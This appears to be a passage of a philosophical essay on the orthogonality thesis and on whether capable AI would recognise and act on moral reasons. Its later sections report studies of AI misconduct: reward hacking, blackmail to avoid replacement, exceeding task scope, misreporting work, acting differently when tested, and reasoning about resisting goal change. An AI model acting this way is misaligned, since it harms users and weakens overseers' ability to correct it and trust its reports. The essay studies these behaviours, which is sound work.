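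The thesis has exceptions. An agent that badly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system couldn't hold a very complex goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that took the agent twenty years to check. The thesis doesn't imply that every remaining combination of intelligence and goal is equally easy to build. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

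In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. He points out that we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of them. The planning would be much the same if we loved paperclips for their own sake. But a critic could reply that we would want the money for sensible purposes, and that a mind able to plan so well would see that paperclips are worthless in themselves.

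An argument from Armstrong is harder to answer. Suppose engineers built an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. They could connect it to an AI of human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, then take that option. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with a paperclip goal. The oracle only answers questions, and most critics would accept that a mind of human ability can have a foolish goal. So anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why nobody could build such a pair.

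### If beliefs can motivate

Bostrom considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it. The objection fails if beliefs can't motivate by themselves, as the Humean theory of motivation holds. But Bostrom doesn't want the orthogonality thesis to depend on that theory, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the theory is false.

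Bostrom suggests three ways a capable system could pursue an arbitrary goal even if some beliefs can motivate action. The system might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs motivate it to do. It might never acquire the motivating beliefs, however intelligent it is. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire, although it pursues its goal with great intelligence.

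These suggestions are not equally convincing. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, finds it hard to imagine an AI with nothing that works like a belief or a desire. The contributor thinks the suggestion about missing beliefs is harder to refute, because Bostrom only has to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs about value, not that a superintelligence would never have them. The suggestion about overriding desires is also plausible, since people's stronger motives often override their weaker ones.

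Bostrom also grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is motivated to act accordingly. Even then, he argues, an agent might reason impeccably about means and ends but lack a faculty it needs to comprehend those facts. This is close to what McDowell would say about Trifonov, who understood loans and fairs perfectly well but couldn't see why he should repay the officer. Bostrom claims only that such an agent is possible, not that engineers are likely to build one.

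### Four links between capability and good conduct

The hope that a superintelligence must act well depends on four claims.

1. *Independent reasons:* there are reasons for the agent to act that don't depend on its goals.
2. *Capable recognition:* a sufficiently capable agent will recognise these reasons.
3. *Motivation:* recognising a reason moves the agent, at least to some degree, to act on it.
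4. *Priority:* this motivation outweighs the agent's existing goals.

The hope is justified only if all four claims are true. Capable recognition is a stronger claim than Recognition because it applies to agents that are very good at predicting and planning, even if they are not fully rational and fully informed.

Suppose an AI system runs a paperclip factory and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can have this goal without having feelings about paperclips. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and this one ends up making paperclips wherever it starts. The system works out that it could make a million more by diverting a river to cool its machines. A town downstream would lose its water.

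If reasons depend on an agent's goals, as Humeans think, the people's thirst doesn't by itself give the system a reason to leave the river alone. The system might have such a reason if the town supplied its wire, but not once it could get wire elsewhere. On this view, the hope fails because there are no reasons independent of the system's goals, so the system isn't overlooking any. The townspeople still have strong reasons, based on what they themselves care about, to switch it off.

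Suppose instead that their thirst does count against diverting the river. The system can predict how many people will fall ill and knows that almost everyone would call the plan monstrous. But as the Bayesian example showed, someone can know facts like these without becoming any more confident that they count against an action. If the system uses people's moral opinions only to predict how hard they will resist, it may never evaluate whether those opinions are correct.

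Now suppose that the system does ask, and correctly concludes that it has a decisive reason to leave the river alone. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, this conclusion will change the system's behaviour only by connecting with something it already wants. It wants only paperclips, so it could believe the conclusion and still start digging.

Finally, suppose that recognising the reason does give the system some motivation. It might be willing to give up a thousand paperclips to keep the town supplied with water. But diverting the river would make it a million, so it diverts the river and the town loses its water, even though Motivation is true in this case.

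The main views differ about where the hope fails, if it does.

| | Independent reasons | Capable recognition | Motivation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humean** | Usually denies it. | Grants it for the reasons the agent has, which come from its goals. | Grants it where a suitable desire is already there. | Leaves it open in general, but an agent with one desire has nothing to outweigh that desire. |
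| **Rationalist** | Grants it. | Grants it only if capable agents must also be fully rational. | Grants it for a rational agent. | Grants it for a fully rational agent, which does what it sees most reason to do. |
| **Defender of a fallible ability** | Grants it. | Leaves it open, since a capable agent may lack the ability. | Leaves it open. | Leaves it open. |

Some philosophers' views don't fit the table. Smith, for example, explains an agent's reasons by what it would desire if it were ideal, but he thinks every ideal agent would want to protect everyone's rational capacities. If he is right, an ideal version of the paperclip system would want the townspeople to survive.

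The rationalist's answers, which look the most reassuring, concern a fully rational agent. They should reassure the town only if anything capable of diverting the river must also be rational in this demanding sense. The paperclip system could plan brilliantly and still fall far short of that standard, like the con man in the discussion of Smith's ideal agent. A rationalist could then correctly criticise the system as irrational, but the town would still be without its water.

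Someone who thinks recognising reasons is a fallible ability has to ask where a machine would get it. McDowell holds that humans get it from a decent upbringing. AI systems get their abilities from training, and developers train them largely to be capable. We can't tell from philosophy alone whether training a system to be capable also makes it able to recognise reasons. We need evidence about how learning works.

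### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on an ambiguity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept both, but each only in a different sense of "intelligence". A system that escaped our control would need *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, no conclusion follows from combining them.

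If both premises use general intelligence, Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligent agent to be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them, as humans can. If both use instrumental intelligence, it is harder to see how the agent becomes dangerous. A chess program, for example, knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it needs electricity and that people might cut the supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider these things would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

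An agent can probably take a wider view of how to achieve its goal without questioning the goal itself. A burglar who considers the weather, the guard's shifts and the price of silver takes a wider view than one who considers only the lock. These thoughts help him burgle the house, but wondering whether he should be a burglar doesn't. Similarly, a chess program can discover that it needs electricity by searching for what would help it win, and that search could be enough to make it dangerous.

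Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since it could consider any thought that a human can, but denies that it would have to reach the conclusions Müller and Cannon expect. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program and ask why it couldn't think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal. Häggström answers that if "better" means "better for winning at Go", the claim is false, and a superintelligence would be clever enough to reject it.

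Häggström's reply works only if "better" does mean that, and he acknowledges the difficulty. Müller and Cannon presumably mean that keeping promises is better in a sense that doesn't depend on the program's goals. If there is such a sense, a more intelligent program might be more likely to accept the claim. So his reply depends on whether there are reasons independent of the program's goals.

Dung's reply avoids this problem. He is willing to suppose that a superintelligence would give the best answers in the world to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis concerns the system's final goals, and the system might not care about those answers. In terms of the four links, Müller and Cannon have argued at most for capable recognition, and the hope also requires Motivation and Priority.

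Müller and Cannon foresaw this reply and doubted that it would help. They ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But an agent can lack *moral* motivation and still be strongly motivated in other ways, as the paperclip system is when it digs a canal.

### Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are worthless?

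A simpler argument, common on internet forums, is that if there are objective truths about what is worth pursuing, a system far cleverer than any human would surely discover them, as it would discover mathematical truths. It would then see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would change its goal.

The comparison with mathematics is less helpful than it looks. A system that wants paperclips needs mathematics to design its machines, and a mathematical mistake may make them fail. But a mistake about whether paperclips are worth making will not reduce the number it makes.

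Armstrong thinks much of the appeal of such arguments comes from their wording. The claim that all rational beings designed by humans would come to share the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all highly efficient algorithms designed by humans would end up doing the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, because a chess program is narrow and the forum argument is about systems that can think about anything. But it shows that we need an explanation of how getting better at pursuing a goal would lead a system to doubt that goal.

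Designers would also try to prevent any such change. For example, if criminals suspected that their AI would become kinder as it became more intelligent, they would do all they could to stop it. Armstrong points out that anyone who expects all advanced AIs to converge on the same morality must also think these efforts would fail. He adds that designers who fail to give a system their chosen goal won't necessarily give it a better one. Random accidents and faulty engineering could just as easily produce a wider range of goals.

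A reader's reply to the forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The reader thinks it is obviously true that someone could in principle build a highly intelligent machine with a strange goal, but false that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally practical, because humans would find some much easier to build than others. This is a better basis for optimism than the post's own argument, because it requires only that the methods people actually use tend to produce systems with decent goals, not that every superintelligence would abandon a goal like making paperclips.

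### Does moral learning come with general learning?

Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) explores whether there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove a system's ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

Part of Railton's case comes from studies of children. By about nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do, and over the next few years they learn that others may want and believe different things. Railton thinks they learn much of this by constantly forming expectations and correcting them, as they do when they learn about objects or language. People are the most important part of infants' surroundings, so infants can't predict what will happen without modelling other people's minds. By the age of three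 or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm.

Psychopathy provides some evidence in the other direction, because people who don't develop normal ethical sensitivity often have other difficulties. Railton cites research finding that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This counts against the popular picture of the psychopath as a cool and brilliant planner.

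He acknowledges that manipulative, "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and do well for a long time. But he thinks exploiting a community is easier than building and sustaining one that is good at gaining knowledge, and that the second task is closer to the aim of AI research. For instance, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they all shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

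Dung gives Railton the same reply he gives Müller and Cannon, distinguishing moral ability from moral goals. The reply is less effective against Railton, who is interested in more than the ability to answer moral questions. Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features *and respond appropriately to them*. A system that saw the town's thirst as a reason and diverted the river anyway wouldn't have this capacity. If general intelligence did bring this capacity, a generally intelligent system would reliably respond appropriately to ethically relevant features as well as know about them.

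A more effective reply is that a learner may need only part of this capacity. The paperclip system needs an accurate model of the townspeople, because they may fight back. Railton suggests that an artificial system could understand people by modelling their inner states, without sharing their feelings, and could then give their goals intrinsic weight when it chooses what to do. Learning to predict people would push a system towards an accurate model of them, but it wouldn't obviously push the system to give their goals any weight. Con men, for example, rely on understanding their victims without giving intrinsic weight to their victims' goals.

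Cooperation doesn't clearly close this gap. Cars in a fleet may share data because they all have the same goal, as a thousand copies of the paperclip system would. An agent that needs the town's help has grounds to bargain with it, and Railton is right that such bargains don't require human emotions. But if an agent keeps bargains only because they are useful, a town that has nothing to offer and no way to resist can't expect much from it.

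Dung's positive argument is based on how engineers train AI systems. In standard *reinforcement learning*, they specify a reward function, which scores what the system does, and the system learns to get the highest score it can. The same methods work for almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. A game-playing system may learn to collect rewards by going round in circles indefinitely, and become superhumanly good at this pointless activity. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, as Dung suggests, then how skilled such systems are is independent of what goals they have.

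He leaves open whether developers could use any reward function whatsoever to train a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If they couldn't, a very capable system's goals would be less free to vary. His argument may also not apply to systems trained in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be. A system's goals may also differ from what it was rewarded for. A system rewarded for making paperclips might come to pursue something that merely accompanied them during training, such as the count on a display, which would be no better as a goal.

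Railton and Dung therefore disagree less than they seem to. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be ethical, and Dung leaves open that training could make one ethical. A root connection might exist in children, who depend on other people for years, but not in a system that learns mainly by maximising a score. Developers might be able to create this connection deliberately by rewarding a system for taking account of people's interests in every task it learns.

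### Adding up the philosophers

Häggström describes the most direct philosophical route to optimism, although he is sceptical about it. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it combines three claims:

- *realism*, that there is an objectively true morality
- *cognitivism*, by which he means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is
- *internalism*, that any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows what it is will act accordingly.

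If all three claims are true, the paperclip system will stop making paperclips, unless making them happens to be the right thing to do. These claims correspond closely to the four links. His internalism is much stronger than the usual kind, because it includes Priority as well as Motivation.

Ordinary strong internalism gives the optimist little reassurance, as the case of the landlord showed. If an agent can't count as recognising a moral reason until it has some motivation to act on it, Motivation is easy to defend but capable recognition is harder, because we would first have to show that a capable agent acquires that motivation.

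Some optimists might appeal to what philosophers believe. Dung cites figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. Internalism had less support than realism, at 41.18 per cent.

There are several reasons not to treat the product of the figures for realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 0.27) as the probability that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

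The figures are shares of philosophers who hold each view. If 65 per cent of philosophers hold a view, it doesn't necessarily have a 65 per cent chance of being true.

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of philosophers who accept both views only if the two opinions are independent. If everyone answered both questions, the figures alone allow that share to be anywhere from about 7 to about 41 per cent. Dung thinks that being a moral realist clearly makes someone more likely to be an externalist. If that is right, the share should be below the 27 per cent that multiplying gives.

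The survey also left out much of what the optimist needs. It had no question about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, though Dung says few philosophers now hold it. People who accept internalism may have the conditional version in mind, which might not apply to a superintelligence. And a philosopher can believe that humans can know moral truths without believing that every capable planner would discover them.

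Häggström agrees that we should be uncertain about the Tall Order. This uncertainty lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. Earlier, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined moral realism as one of four challenges to the theory that includes the orthogonality thesis. He concluded that the challenges justified caution about the theory's predictions but were "far from conclusive".

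Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2014. Suppose the true morality tells us to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would rearrange matter into whatever form produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be that form, so it would replace us. It would be acting well if that morality is true, but this isn't the outcome most optimists were hoping for.

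### Resisting a change of goal

Besides failing to acquire better goals, the paperclip system might try to avoid acquiring them. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it usually has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from changing them. In Dung's example, a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because he might then join that team.

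The same reasoning applies when an agent thinks about its own goals. Häggström imagines a system that wants paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips there will be. By that standard, it should nearly always keep the goal it has.

There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it. An agent may also already have a goal about what its goals should be, such as becoming more compassionate. Häggström describes a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip system and its paperclips unless the system agrees to care about ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The system accepts because there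 will be more paperclips than if it refused. It ends up with a better goal, but it hasn't recognised any reason to care about ecosystems.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than maximising paperclips. This resembles the Humean habit of finding a half-conscious desire behind every change of heart, and it has the same weakness, because no change of goal could count as evidence against it. Häggström later admitted that his answer was somewhat circular. The answer assumes that a capable agent can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

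Humans also seem to be counterexamples, since they change what they care about. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people care about their children, their countries and their gods for their own sake, and they sometimes starve themselves for a cause. His better reply is that humans may be different from AI systems. Bostrom adds that we may let our goals drift because we often don't know precisely what they are.

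The argument about resisting change shows how a capable agent might avoid coming to recognise a reason and being strongly motivated to act on it. It doesn't show that a system already in that position would ignore the reason. A man who enjoys meat may refuse to visit a slaughterhouse because he suspects that the visit would make him a vegetarian. Similarly, the paperclip system might predict that thinking hard about the town would make it less devoted to paperclips, and so decide not to. If it were developing an ability to recognise reasons, it might even remove that ability because it threatened production. The better the system was at predicting its own behaviour, the earlier it could do this.

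An agent with good goals would have the same kind of reason to protect them. A system that wanted the town to have clean water would resist being changed to care only about paperclips, because the town might then go thirsty. If its designers had made a small mistake about what the town needed, it would also resist being corrected.

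## What tests of AI systems show about recognising and acting on reasons

Nobody has built the paperclip system, but researchers now test systems that can plan, write software and discuss ethics. Most of these are *language models*, which developers train first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic scoring programs rate highly. The tests bear on two of the four links. If capable recognition holds, more capable models should be better at recognising what counts for and against an action. If recognition motivates, a model's correct judgements about reasons should affect what it does.

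### Does moral judgement improve with capability?

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with members of the public. They asked both groups to pick out the morally relevant features of twelve short moral stories from earlier research, weigh those features, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four did better at picking out the relevant features.

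Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories had made this too easy, because a writer who says that someone "steals" something and leaves out details like the weather has already indicated what matters. They prepared twelve new stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest, did worst, though its score implies that assessors would have preferred its answer about 41 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, did about as well as the public, but it may have had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues had used it to rewrite the stories.

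The second experiment is more relevant, because McDowell's kind person is good at noticing what matters in an untidy situation. But its results depend on who was judging. The assessors, who were members of the public, rated professional philosophers no higher than other members of the public. Perhaps philosophers are no better at noticing what matters, or perhaps the assessors couldn't tell.

Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should include. Strong models' answers had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the checklists. Because a sensible answer needn't mention everything relevant, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, and used an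 automated judge to see how many of the philosophers' points the models included. The first three models in the table were among the most capable available, and the other four are small.

| Model | Philosophers' points found in its checklist (%) | Score for its ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
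| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

On checklists, the large models averaged about 87 per cent and the small ones about 84. For ordinary answers the gap was much wider, at roughly 70 per cent to 55. Small models may therefore be able to list what is relevant nearly as well as large ones but be worse at using it, though more recent small models don't show this weakness. Qwen 3.5 comes in versions with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and for ordinary answers the smaller version scored 72.4 per cent and the larger one 71.4.

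These results give little support to the idea that moral judgement improves steadily with capability. They don't refute it either, because the test may be too easy to separate good judges from excellent ones. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. After they had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reword these criteria, the average score of 13 models, including those two, rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

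### Agreement with people, or something more?

A checklist can also score well by including nearly everything. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. More than half of the models' unique points were about reasoning well, such as admitting uncertainty or connecting the argument to the conclusion, rather than what was at stake. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits.

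Even a perfect score would show only that a model had found what philosophers think matters. Kilov and colleagues compare this with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic problems. It would reproduce their mistakes, and we wouldn't call it good at arithmetic. But in arithmetic we can check the answers without asking anyone's opinion. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to scoring models against a human standard, because people's values differ, and proposes looking at the structure of a model's judgements instead. That avoids choosing whose values to use as the standard, but it can't show that the judgements are correct, since the values of Street's Caligula also have an excellent structure.

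A model might also give the right answer for a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe someone deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders. On their account, the donor gets things right if she donates because people are dying, but not if she donates because most doctors have brown eyes. We could identify the second kind of donor by changing the doctors' eye colour and seeing whether the donations stopped. Researchers have run similar tests on language models. Zhu and Lazar cite a finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that their own results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

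Tests are more informative if they assess whether a model recognises moral reasons separately from whether its judgements affect its conduct. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if this requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But on that definition, someone could recognise every moral reason and still be incompetent because he didn't care.

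*Reasoning or Rhetoric? (2026)* compares the moral justifications of 13 models with their choices, using the idea that moral reasoning develops in stages. Some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. People also do this when they choose what suits them and then find a principle to defend it. A model trained on many such defences could produce one for almost any choice.

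### Cheating and knowing it

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows a more striking gap. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 software and research tasks with automatic scoring, and o3 sometimes cheated by interfering with the scoring or using a stored answer. Exploiting such loopholes to get a high score instead of doing the task is called *reward hacking*. The model did this in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set.

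After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its conduct was in line with what the user wanted, so in those cases it may have misunderstood. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 out of 20 attempts. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

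When METR asked o3 what the user intended, o3's answer showed that it had the relevant information, but not that it recognised the information as counting against the plan. What a user intends is an ordinary psychological fact, and an agent can know such a fact without treating it as a reason. A burglar, for example, knows that the householder doesn't intend him to have the silver, but he may not see this as a reason to leave it alone. The answer therefore doesn't show that o3 is like the amoralist landlord, who knows that the eviction is wrong and doesn't care.

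o3 also gave its answer only when METR asked, after it had made the plan. METR confirmed that o3's private reasoning often included how to cheat, but a model can work out how to cheat without considering whether it should.

Suppose, though, that o3 did recognise a reason not to cheat. Motivation would still require only that it had *some* inclination to stop. Reminding it of the reason should then have reduced the cheating a little, and METR saw almost no reduction. But METR ran each version of the instructions only 20 times, so if the reminder had stopped o3 from cheating in one run, nobody could have distinguished this from chance.

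Anthropic (2025) came closer to testing a moral judgement in *Agentic Misalignment*. It gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Instructions against such conduct reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

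Blackmail is wrong whatever the developer's rules say, so the blackmail test avoids one difficulty with the METR study. But it doesn't show that the models sincerely judged blackmail to be wrong. They had learned from text in which people often call blackmail unethical, so they would probably have called it unethical whether or not they recognised any reason against it. Hare's idea that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, to report what others call right or wrong, is more plausible for a language model than for a person. Some of the conduct may also be imitation, since fiction contains many threatened machines that turn on their owners.

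### Later systems

More recent models show that such conduct can change quickly from one version to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI says it had changed both Astra's initial training text and how it graded Astra's conduct in later training.

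The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled its planned October release after internal tests. The model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Her criticism was of the model's conduct, and leaves open whether it would have admitted, if asked, that it had no permission.

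OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If greater capability brought better conduct, we would expect conduct to improve more steadily.

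Systems from different companies also differ widely in how often they exploit flaws in the way they are scored. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured this, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three are newer than o3. It is hard to believe that Grok and Gemini are too unintelligent to realise that they are cheating, so the difference probably lies in how the developers trained their models.

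Low rates of misconduct in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that this depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the tests have some value.

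Staying within authorised limits is also a poor measure of whether an AI system recognises moral reasons. Huckleberry Finn broke the rules when he helped Jim escape slavery, and a more obedient boy would have handed Jim over. A model that never exceeds its instructions may recognise that doing so would harm people, or may just have learned to follow instructions. A developer has good grounds to want obedience in either case, particularly while nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

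### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Yet when they asked the resulting model about unrelated matters, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

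They also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and this model didn't change in the same way. So writing insecure code wasn't enough to cause the change. Something like a willingness to harm the person asking for help seems to have spread.

The experiment shows that a modest amount of training can change what a capable system pursues. The training changed GPT-4o's conduct without giving it an argument or any new fact about humans, as brain surgery might give a woman an interest in counting blades of grass. This fits Dung's claim that the goals of such systems depend on how people train them. But the new conduct showed up in only a fifth of the answers, so "goal" may be too strong a word. The model seems to have acquired an unreliable tendency rather than a settled final goal like the paperclip system's.

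It also shows that developers can't always change one value without affecting others. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing which traits go together. People who secretly sabotage a customer's work are often dishonest and callous in other ways. The model may therefore fit the new examples more easily by becoming more like such a person in general than by learning a habit specific to code. If so, good conduct might also spread from a narrow set of examples, which would be encouraging for developers.

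These connections give some support to Railton's hypothesis that ethical learning is closely connected to general learning. But the hypothesis requires a connection between ethical sensitivity and intelligence, whereas Betley and colleagues found connections among values. Their model became malicious but could still write code and hold a conversation.

### Two readings of the results

A Humean will find most of this unsurprising. On her view, o3 knew what the user wanted but had no desire to provide it, and it had learned in training to pursue high scores. Telling it more about the user's wishes couldn't change its behaviour unless it had a desire that the information would help it satisfy, but changing its training could, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests.

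However, it isn't clear that o3 wanted a high score. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests, so they must have learned to cheat earlier. On one task, models often wrote code to read stored answers that didn't exist. That could be a sensible plan based on a false belief, but METR suspects it is a habit left over from training. If a Humean counts every such habit as a desire, her explanation will fit whatever a model does.

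Someone who thinks recognising reasons is a fallible ability can say that these models have it only in part. They pick out what matters in a tidy story, but some miss it when the story is full of distractions. o3 cheated over 43 times as often on the set of tasks where it could see exactly how METR would score its work. Seeing the scoring method might affect a model somewhat as drink affects the father in McDowell's example, who only half takes in why he should go home. Betley and colleagues' model could be a case of bad upbringing, in which learning to treat one group of people badly made it worse at recognising reasons in general.

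The two readings differ on whether judgement should change along with conduct. If training had only given GPT-4o new desires, we might expect it to keep stating that enslaving people is wrong while acting more harmfully. Its stated opinions changed too, which looks more like damage to an ability to recognise reasons. A Humean can answer that stating an opinion is just another action for a language model, so training that makes it malicious will change its stated opinions along with the rest of its behaviour. To decide between the readings, researchers would need evidence of a model's judgements beyond what it has learned to say.

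Rationalists can accept all of these results because their claim is about fully rational and fully informed agents, and a model whose moral judgement shifts with an irrelevant detail is neither. Knoks and Slavkovik say that developers design reinforcement-learning agents to be rational only in the narrow sense of efficiently achieving specified goals.
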